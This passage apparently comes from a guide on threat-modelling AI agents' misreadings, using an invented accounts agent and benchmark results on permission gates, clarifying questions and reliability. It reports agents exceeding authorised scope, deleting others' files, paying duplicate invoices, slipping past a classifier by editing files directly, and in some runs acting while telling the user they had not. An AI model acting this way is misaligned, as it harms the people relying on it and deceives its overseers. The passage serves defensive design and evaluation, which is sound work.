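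A tool that helps with the analysis can cause hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, for example, that the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors, or that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. The model might also misread the description, so a person who knows the system should check the control structure before the team relies on anything derived from it.

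A small team could use FMEA for the whole agent and save STPA for the actions that could do the most damage, such as scheduling payments. It should also use STPA on any action that changes what the agent can see later. In the lift firm's case, archiving a supplier removed the record that the agent needed three years later, yet that action looks harmless and would probably get a low severity rating.

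## Which controls limit the harm, and how well do they work?

A team can act at three points to reduce the harm from a misreading. It can make the agent less likely to choose the wrong action, catch the action before it runs, or keep the loss small if it does run. Roughly,

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times p \times m \times L$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, *p* the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action on one of them, *m* the share of those actions that every check misses, and *L* the average loss from one that gets through.

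Stating the scope of a request, asking questions and labelling sources lower *p*, but they depend on the agent acting better when it has better information. Human approval and automatic permission gates lower *m*, which requires a person or a program to recognise a bad action. Tight permissions, sandboxes, undo and backups mostly lower *L*, and they still work when everybody has misread the situation.

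The factors aren't independent, since a vague request can mislead both the agent and whatever checks it.

### Stating the scope and naming the target

The easiest control is to add a sentence to the request stating what the agent may change. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. With the original requests, Claude Code made changes outside the authorised scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. The researchers then added a scope statement to each request, such as one that allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to the "auth" component. In 384 reruns, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

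The researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user has to think of the rule before stating it, and this control usually fails because nobody thought of the rule.

If a user specifies only one thing, it should probably be the target. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, varying how clearly each gave the action, the target and the stakes. When the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs if the request named a unique target, but in only 8.6% with the vaguest targets. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Most of the models were small, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger agents.

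Labelling sources means recording the author of each piece of text, so that the agent can distinguish a colleague's note from its user's request. The label can get lost when one agent delegates to another, so Anthropic's auto mode checks a task when it is delegated, while the checker can still identify it as the agent's choice. This adds a check to every handoff, and the model may still ignore a correct label.

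### Will the agent ask?

A clarifying question takes the user a few seconds and can prevent the error, but the agent has to notice that it is missing something. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing or blurring one kind of information at a time in 48 tasks. It ran every version on 20 pairings of models and products, 20,160 runs in total.

The agents asked about what was missing or requested other help in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening private files. They completed 77.5% of the tasks with a missing constraint, about as many as with full instructions, and broke the unstated rule in every run they completed. The test is harsh because nobody had told the agents the rule, but real agents face the same situation when a user forgets to mention one.

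The agents' questions got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results the same system achieved when given full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, because the agents rarely asked questions in those cases.

Higher stakes don't seem to make agents ask more. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. They asked questions in more runs as the target became vaguer, and the share of runs with a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% across five combinations of model and product. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question ("which of these branches?"), while a large blast radius signals danger without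 pointing to a missing fact.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of caution when it tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly stopped in 58.5% of cases where acting would change something and 61.8% of cases where the task only involved reading and reporting.

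Some agents also stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the action but told the user it hadn't. Teams testing this control should therefore check the action log as well as the agent's final message.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions more often may not be enough. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given only prompting either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

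Training can help agents recognise when to ask for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether a question was necessary in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods with similar asking rates had much worse judgement, so a team that measures only how often an agent asks may end up with one that constantly asks unnecessary questions.

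For known ambiguities, the team can take the decision away from the agent. A program could make the agent ask whenever a supplier search returns more than one match. That would catch the case of the two Harlows, but it wouldn't stop the agent from breaking a rule that nobody had written down.

### What people approve

Human approval is the simplest check on an action. The harness shows a person the command and waits for a yes or no. The main drawback is the attention it requires, and it typically fails through approval fatigue, when people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them.

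Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands.

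The published totals also show how often the two checks failed together:

| | Gate blocked it | Gate allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the gate missed. Adding their review to the gate would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person clicking through prompts may not be a useful second barrier.

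The experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, so neither percentage measures how well people or the gate would detect a payment to a company with a plausible name.

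Fatigue seems to be part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be about design or taste rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. This supports reserving confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes actions, as in the rules for the calendar agent.

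The prompt also has to show the fact that might be wrong. A clerk who sees "pay Harlow Printing Supplies £900" has no reason to object. If the prompt shows the company number from the invoice beside the one in the supplier's record, the clerk can see that they differ.

### Anthropic's figures for its automatic gate

An automatic permission gate uses a program, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, instead of a person to approve or block an agent's actions. In auto mode, actions that only read, search or edit files inside the project go ahead without a check. The classifier examines nearly everything else in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking, and the second re-examines whatever the first flagged. If the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session,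 a person takes over.

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from its own staff's use of Claude Code. The gate blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (about 40) and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine). The second stage accounts for much of that miss rate, since the first stage alone missed 6.6%. But the first stage alone also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, which would have interrupted people far more often.

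With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The gate might do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate interpreted consent too broadly, as with "clean up the PR". It also sometimes treated one approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

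Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That difference may not be due to the gate, because nobody assigned the sessions to the two modes at random. Developers may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make that mode look worse. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode. Since the comparison covers only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, neither percentage measures the rate of serious harm in ordinary use.

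Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all these tests, including the one in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison accepts that the gate is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that 11% of the planted commands would still have run.

### AmPermBench: 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same product in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a far higher miss rate. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The permitted targets closely resemble others that the agent must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

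Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions in auto mode that would change something. The gate let through 115 of the 142 that were out of scope (81.0%). Overall, the gate raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Part of the problem was that the classifier never examined the agent's action in 93 of the 253 cases, because the agent edited a project file directly. Anthropic lets such edits through because people can review them later in version control. In AmPermBench, however, the files represented the state of the system, so removing a line cancelled a job. The agent often edited files when it couldn't find the usual command. Some real projects also control live systems through files, and a team with such a project should have the classifier check edits to those files.

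The classifier did badly even on the actions it examined. It missed 64 of 91 out-of-scope actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%). It was stricter about both kinds of action in tasks on live systems than in low-risk tasks. The overall miss rate fell from 88.1% in low-risk tasks to 74.7% in live-system tasks, but the share of permitted actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

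A language model graded the actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of the grades agreed with 44. Some grades may therefore be wrong, but Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing all six disputed grades would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### How both results can be right

The two miss rates describe different mixtures of cases. Suppose a gate misses 10% of clear overreach and 70% of ambiguous overreach. If 12% of the overreach in ordinary work is ambiguous, the overall miss rate is

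$$0.88 \times 10\% + 0.12 \times 70\% \approx 17\%$$

The first two percentages are invented, but they show how the same gate could miss 17% of cases at Anthropic and about 70% of the actions it examined in AmPermBench. A force-push looks dangerous whatever the user said, but a command to delete a colleague's branch differs from a command to delete the user's own only in the branch name. Ji and colleagues also say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately tested the boundary of what users had authorised.

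Yang and colleagues found a deeper reason when they reused the AmPermBench tasks in November 2026. The gates in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, but 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the tools had returned. For example, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the gate approved its attempt to delete another person's.

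Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the gate was wrong to approve the deletion, even though nobody had stated the rule it missed. The colleague would lose the files whether or not the approval counts as an error.

The researchers then gave the gates the same recorded actions again, this time with the scope statement added to the request:

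| Gate | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from those above because the researchers repeated the original decisions. The same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses in three runs, so small differences mean little. The improvements from stating the scope are much larger than this variation.

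Giving the gate a stronger model or more information didn't achieve the same result. In Codex and Qwen Code, stronger models missed about as many actions as weaker ones. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer many queries and the product treats a refusal as a block. A separate test used ten model set-ups with one checking procedure. Adding tool results changed the miss rate from 58% to 62% when there was no scope statement, and reduced it from 9% to 2% when there was one. For example, a tool result showing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the scope statement limits deletion to the user's own files.

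A gate that has to infer consent can therefore misread a vague request just as the agent did, because both work from the same sentence. This makes the gate a weak safeguard against the scope errors such requests cause. Stating the scope lowers both *p* and *m*. A team can write standing rules for the agent and the gate once, such as "never change anything another person owns", so that users don't have to remember them.

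A clear rule doesn't help if the gate doesn't apply it. When the scope was stated, Codex's gate rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage looked small or reversible. A team should decide in advance whether low risk can make up for missing permission.

Scope statements also can't show what an unfamiliar command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approval system that runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of its effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. With the report, the approver could see the overwritten code and blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files itself.

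Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and each task cost $0.019, barely more than without the report. The report should work well for catching misreadings of the environment, provided the sandbox resembles the real system. It would help less with the email to the wrong Mike, because it would show one message sent, as expected.

### Limits that work whatever the agent believed

The remaining controls don't require anyone to recognise the error.

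| Control | How it works | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the permissions that the current task needs | Somebody has to work out what each task needs | The task needs the dangerous permission, as when emailing Mike |
| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated environment | Each new tool needs configuring, and many tasks need a network connection | A configuration error leaves it connected to real systems |
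| Undo | The system delays an action or keeps the means to reverse it | Delays and extra storage | Nobody notices in time, or the effect is outside the system |
| Backup beyond the agent's reach | A separate account keeps copies that the agent can't change or delete | Storage and practice at restoring | The agent's credentials also work on the backup, or the latest work isn't in it |

An agent's permissions should be limited to what each task needs, because a broad role gives it unnecessary power in every job. The agent may also choose too broad a role when it grants access. When a member of Anthropic's staff asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, and the gate stopped it. A fixed limit on which roles the agent can grant would have stopped it without relying on a model to detect the mismatch between the request and the role.

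A team can find unnecessary permissions by experiment. The method in *Aletheia* (2026) removes a permission that a project's rules request, reruns a coding task and tests the resulting program. If the program still works, the task probably didn't need the permission. Other tasks might still need it, so the team should repeat the test on a range of normal work.

Restrictions can also be strict enough to make some tasks impossible. The benchmark in *Permission Denied* (2026) checks for this by replaying a known solution under the strictest policy. A team can do the same before blaming its agent for a failure. If permissions regularly block legitimate work, users will look for ways round them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission prompts switched off.

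The tightest limits belong on systems that many things depend on, such as traffic routing, alerts and storage quotas. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents exceeded their scope in 60–77% of runs on tasks involving such systems, compared with 14–38% on tasks that required changing a single object, such as a branch or a file.

An undo mechanism has to cover the work that the agent could destroy. Version control can restore committed files but not uncommitted changes. Anthropic's gate now checks the repository's status before allowing a command that might discard uncommitted changes. A one-day hold on payments works only if somebody reviews the held payments before the day ends.

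Backups need separate credentials and storage. A second copy under a different account would have survived both the PocketOS deletion and the clean-up that deleted files through the Windows junctions. The team should also practise restoring the copy, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

These limits deserve priority where loss is recoverable. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful deletions a year and each one that runs costs £1,000. A gate that misses 17% of them leaves an expected loss of £1,700 a year. If the team's requests are as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench and the gate misses 70%, the expected loss is £7,000. A backup that reduces the cost of each deletion to £50 would cut the expected loss to £350, even at the higher miss rate.

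Controls on disclosure have to act before the message is sent. A backup can't undo the email to the wrong Mike, because the supplier has already read it. The team could allow the agent to send project files only to addresses on the project's own list, or hold emails containing those files for a few minutes so that the user can cancel.

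## How are misreadings written into a threat model, ranked and tested?

A team that has chosen its controls still needs to record which misreading each one should stop, how much that misreading matters, and how anyone would notice if the control failed. The procedure below produces that record in eight steps:

1. On the data-flow diagram, mark every point where the agent must infer something that nobody states.
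2. At each point, ask what the agent could get wrong about the source, the instruction, the state of the environment, the setting and the goal.
3. Write each plausible error as an entry in a fixed form.
4. List innocent and hostile causes separately.
5. Rank the entries by impact, then use likelihood to choose a response.
6. Give each entry at least one control that works even if the agent misreads the situation.
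7. Write a test.
8. Reopen the entry when the model, prompt, tools or data change.

The procedure combines published parts, but nobody has tested the whole against alternatives such as using FMEA or STPA alone. It may find no more misreadings than they do, or it may take longer.

### Marking the diagram

The accounts department's agent receives text from suppliers and the finance manager, reads the supplier records and the payment log, and sends commands to the payment system and the archive. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to map how the system builds its prompt, what it reads from memory, which tools it calls, what outside data it takes in and where people approve its actions. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that failures often come from gaps where one component hands over to another and relies on unstated intent,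 so the connections between components deserve particular attention.

To find those gaps, the team can write beside each arrow what the agent receives and what it must know before it acts. The agent has to infer anything it must know but doesn't receive. For example, an invoice arrives as a PDF with a name, a number and an amount. Before paying it, the agent must know which record belongs to the sender, whether the company owes the money and whether it has already paid.

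The last of these is easy to miss. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a larger accounts system in which a separate agent detects duplicate invoices. The small company has no separate agent for this, so its agent decides whether an invoice is new, even though nobody assigned it that task.

The finished diagram has seven marks:

- **Mailbox:** who wrote this text, and may they give the agent orders?
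- **Finance manager's request:** which invoices does it cover?
- **Supplier records:** which record belongs to the sender?
- **Payment log:** has the company already paid?
- **Payment system:** is it live, and did the last payment go through?
- **Archive:** does anyone still need this record?
- **End of the task:** what counts as finished?

### From a mark to an entry

Suppose a supplier emails to say an invoice is overdue, and the agent checks the payment log. The agent could be wrong about who sent the email (source), which invoice it refers to (referent) or whether the first payment arrived (state). It could mistake a log of practice payments for the real one (setting). It could try to stop the supplier complaining when the manager only wants to pay what the company owes (goal). Seven marks and five questions make 35 prompts, many of which the team can leave blank.

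Each plausible error then becomes one sentence: **the agent mistakes X for Y because Z, and does A, which causes loss L.** In this case, the agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice because the reminder has a new date and file name, and schedules a payment, which makes the company pay the same amount twice.

The team applies the one-correction test to the sentence by correcting Y to X. Z suggests how to prevent the error, A is the action a control has to stop, and L determines the rank. If the team can't fill in Y, the problem probably isn't a misreading. For example, an agent that knowingly uses somebody else's access token hasn't mistaken it for anything else.

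Z may come several steps before the harmful action. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that validates a $45,000 consulting invoice, and places the root cause at the step where the agent looks up the company's payment procedure. An analyst who examined only the final decision would look in the wrong place. This suggests asking whether the accounts agent could mistake an old payment procedure for the current one.

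The next step is to identify how the misleading cue got there. *AgentDoG* (2026) separates failures from their causes, because the same outcome can come from an attacker, a user's error or a fault in the model. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) sorts its test cases by whether the user is unaware of a danger, the user is malicious, or an outsider has planted text. The malicious user is easy to forget in an accounts department, but an employee could word a request so that it covers a friend's invoice.

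Requests to pay twice show why one entry needs both lists. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Those sellers were dishonest by design, but an honest supplier whose bookkeeper resends an invoice makes much the same request. The company can estimate from its mailbox how often honest reminders arrive, but not how many suppliers might try to cheat.

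### Should likelihood affect the ranking?

Microsoft recommends using impact to set priority and likelihood to shape the response. A severe failure gets attention even if it is rare. The team may be able to rely on people to review and escalate rare failures, but frequent ones need automatic controls because people can't keep up with the number of cases.

Microsoft opposes the older practice of multiplying impact by likelihood. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, and multiplying a high impact by a tiny probability creates pressure to dismiss it. The same thing can happen at a much smaller scale. Suppose an agent pays the wrong company once in every 2,000 invoices, which sounds rare. A payment centre that handles 400 invoices a day would make that mistake

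$$\frac{400}{2{,}000} = 0.2 \text{ times a day}$$

or about once every five working days. The small company, with its 2,500 invoices a year, would make it about once every ten months.

This is only an argument against using the chance per action as the likelihood. If the payment centre multiplied impact by events per year instead, the likelihood figure would be about 50, which nobody would call unlikely. The stronger reason to rank by impact first is that teams often have to guess the frequency, which is also the reason to sort an FMEA worksheet by severity. Insurers have the same difficulty. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses assumed scenarios to set the size of losses because systematic claim histories for agents don't yet exist.

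The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over that period, even though total incidents roughly quadrupled. The underlying data are noisy, but a team that gives its agent much more work should expect the same effect.

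The main objection to Microsoft's rule is that somebody has to decide how much to spend. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* defines risk as the frequency of losses times their size, so that a board can compare the expected loss with the price of a control. Suppose each payment to the wrong company costs £300 on average after refunds, and a program that would prevent these errors costs £5,000 a year:

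| | Errors a year | Expected loss | Is the program worth £5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment centre | 50 | £15,000 | Yes |
| Small company | 1.25 | £375 | Not on average cost alone |

Impact alone wouldn't show this difference. The small company should still keep the entry near the top of its list, because losing several large payments could ruin it, but a check by a clerk may be a better use of its money.

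Frequencies are also easy to get wrong. In the FAIR Institute's example, an agent scans 500 vendors a day and sends a malformed legal message after 0.5% of scans. That comes to 2.5 messages a day, but the article gives 2.5 a week. At the article's lowest cost of $50,000 per message, 2.5 messages a week would mean an annual loss of $6.5 million, close to the bottom of its estimate. With 2.5 messages a day and a five-day week, the loss would be $32.5 million.

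The team can combine the two approaches by sorting entries by impact and then using frequency to choose and fund the response. It should record each frequency as events per month or year, state the volume of work it assumed, and write "unknown" where it has no basis for a number.

### The finished entries

For step 6, the team can imagine that the agent is certain it is right. An instruction to "check for duplicates" doesn't help if the agent is sure the reminder is a new invoice. A payment system that blocks payments above the purchase order total still works, but it has to take that total from the order itself, because a figure supplied by the agent could contain the same error.

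Microsoft also advises teams to decide early which actions a system should never take. For example, the accounts agent should never lift a hold on a disputed invoice, and the simplest way to enforce that is to deny it that permission.

The table lists eight entries for the small company's agent. The impact ratings are judgements about this invented company. The last column shows the detail that differs between two otherwise identical test cases.

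| Impact | Entry | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Control that doesn't rely on the agent's reading | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The agent takes Harlow Print for Harlow Printing Supplies, because it compares only names, and pays the wrong company, which may never return the money | Two real suppliers have similar names | A fraudster registers a similar name | The payment system pays only against an open purchase order with that company | The company number on the invoice |
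| High | The agent takes a supplier's "approved" for the finance manager's approval, because the word appears in a forwarded thread, and pays the invoice, which costs up to £10,000 | The supplier's own manager approved the invoice before sending it | The sender invents an approval | The payment system accepts approvals only from the finance manager's login | Who wrote "approved" |
| High | The agent takes the live payment system for the test copy, because the screens look the same, and sends practice payments, which pay out real money | Someone copies live settings into the test system | An insider switches the addresses | The agent's test account has no access to real money | A dummy system's label, "test" or "live" |
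| Medium | The agent takes "clear the March backlog" for permission to pay disputed invoices, because the request doesn't mention them, and pays them, which loses money the company may not owe | The manager forgets the disputes | An employee words the request to cover a friend's invoice | Only a clerk can lift a hold | Whether one invoice is in dispute |
| Medium | The agent takes a reminder for a new invoice, because it has a new date and file name, and schedules a payment, which costs the company the same amount twice | The supplier resends the invoice before the money arrives | The supplier bills twice under different numbers | The payment system refuses to exceed the purchase order's total | Whether the first payment cleared or came back |
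| Medium | The agent takes a quiet supplier for a former one, because it hasn't sent a bill for two years, and archives the record, which deletes the attachments after 30 days | The supplier visits every third year | An employee wants the attachments gone | A separate account keeps copies that the agent can't delete | Whether the service contract is still running |
| Low | The agent takes "submitted" for "paid", because the bank's reply is unclear, and marks the invoice as settled, which leaves the supplier unpaid | The bank is slow to confirm | None likely | A nightly program compares settled invoices with the bank statement | Whether the payment went through |
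| Low | The agent takes an empty queue for a finished job, because its instructions count open invoices, and rejects those it can't match, which leads to late fees | A manager sets a target for the queue | A clerk sets the target to hide a backlog | A weekly report lists every invoice that the company has neither paid nor put on hold | Whether the instructions mention the target |

These controls also have drawbacks. For example, a supplier called out for an urgent repair may have no purchase order, so a clerk would have to handle that invoice.

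### Testing in pairs

For the reminder, both test cases contain the same email and the same record of a first payment. In one, the bank statement shows that the payment cleared, so the agent shouldn't pay again. In the other, the bank returned the money, so the agent should pay again. An agent that does the same thing in both cases isn't taking into account whether the payment cleared. For example, an agent that refuses every reminder passes the first case but fails the second, so the team won't mistake excessive caution for good judgement.

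Qu and colleagues wrote paired prompts that differ only in the paragraph about consent. They also vary whether a scenario permits the action, forbids it or doesn't mention it, so a team could write the same three versions to test an entry about scope. The test should also record every route by which the agent could overstep, including outgoing email and payments.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 synthetic tasks, several of them similar to the accounts agent's work. One task was to match invoices with purchase orders and delivery records. Ten models succeeded when they had the final information from the start, but six of those ten failed when they first saw an outdated delivery record and then received an explicit correction.

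Another comparison resembles the table's "submitted" entry. The agent attempted an operation, such as posting a payment, and got the same unclear reply whether or not the operation had taken effect. The models reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs when it had taken effect and in 14 of 180 when it hadn't. The unclear reply appeared in 310 runs, and in 235 of them the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried. When the replies were clear, the models reached the goal in 70 of 180 runs, so a team that tested only the version in which the operation had taken effect would have missed most of the problem.

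Zhu and colleagues ran each model once in each version, so some of the differences are due to chance. When they compared runs with and without a correction across all tasks, 52 pairs went from success to failure, but 20 went the other way. Three of the models completed no tasks even under the easiest conditions, so stronger agents may handle the changes better.

### How many runs are enough?

A single run without a failure is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

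*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) turns a threat model into repeatable tests by pairing each of 22 threats with 21 attacks and running every pair five times, for 2,310 runs. *DUCTILE* (2026) recommends three clean repetitions of a case during development and at least ten before deployment. If the runs are independent, three clean runs show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least about 37%, and ten show that it is at least about 74%, by the same calculation used for the 720 prompt injections. Ten runs will usually expose an agent that can't tell the two reminder cases apart, but they are very unlikely to catch an error that occurs once in 2,000 invoices. To show with the same confidence that the error is no more common than that, the team would need about 6,000 clean runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned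 LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that finding no failures in 2,000 runs does not establish the failure rate.

The team can get an estimate with fewer runs by testing the difficult cases and then working out how common they are. Suppose 1% of invoices come from a supplier whose name closely resembles another's, and the agent chooses the wrong one in 5% of those cases:

$$1\% \times 5\% = 0.05\% = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

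A test of 200 such invoices should produce about ten errors, while 200 ordinary invoices would probably produce none. The company can get the 1% from its own records. The estimate will be wrong if the test names are harder to tell apart than the real ones, and it leaves out wrong payments that have other causes. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests in this way, which is called accelerated testing, because random tests may rarely reach the riskiest conditions.

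### What should the team measure?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from average success. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks and found that two years of progress in ability brought only small improvements in overall reliability. The table adapts their four dimensions of reliability to the accounts agent.

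| Dimension | Question for the accounts agent | What Rabanser and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it treat the same reminder the same way every time? | Models often failed to repeat a success |
| Robustness | Does it still choose correctly if the manager rephrases a request or a field changes its name? | Technical faults did little harm, but many models remained sensitive to rephrasing |
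| Predictability | Is it less confident when it is wrong? | Confidence had become a better guide to average success, but not always to which tasks would fail |
| Safety, including severity | How often does it break a rule, and how bad is the result? | The newest models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The result on rephrasing matters most for scope errors. A team that tests "clear the March backlog" should also test "get March up to date" and other ways the manager might phrase the request.

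A consistent agent isn't necessarily a correct one. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that pays the wrong Harlow every time gets the maximum score of 1. The measure is still useful because a consistent error is easier to reproduce and fix.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. An invoice-screening task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead. It gives 30% of the score to correct decisions, 30% to the share of faulty invoices caught, and 20% each to naming the fault and explaining it. Suppose six of the 60 invoices are faulty and the tool misses three, but everything else it does is perfect:

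$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 \approx 0.84$$

The tool scores 84% despite missing half the faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting minimum results before the runs begin. A high average doesn't make up for failing a safety minimum. For the accounts agent, one minimum might be that no test payment gets past the purchase-order check.

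That minimum tests the control as well as the agent, which is necessary because a careful agent may never trigger a broken control. The team can send a bad payment directly to the payment system and check whether the system stops it. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing a clerk's approval by mixing incorrect proposals into the clerk's work and blocking them before they do harm.

### When to reopen an entry

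A test result applies only to the agent tested. Pan and colleagues advise teams to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Even models from the same company can behave differently. In Chen, Hsieh and Fu's payment tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it already had, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. All 12 models passed a routine valuation task after making the same four purchases, so a team that retested only routine work could have switched from Opus to Sonnet without noticing the difference.

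Hsu and colleagues distinguish between changes that void earlier test results, changes that need a partial retest, and changes that have no effect. For the accounts agent, a new model would reopen all eight entries. A new way of displaying bank replies might reopen only the "submitted" entry, and a new logo on the invoices would probably reopen none.

Changes in the data are harder to notice because the supplier list changes without a version release. The team can attach a trigger to each entry, such as a program that reopens the wrong-company entry when someone adds a supplier whose name closely resembles an existing one. The team should also redo the ranking after a large increase in the number of invoices, even if the agent hasn't changed.

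The list of triggers will still miss some changes. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which approval expires after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh information. The small company could apply this by suspending the agent's permission to pay unless somebody reruns the three high-impact tests every quarter.
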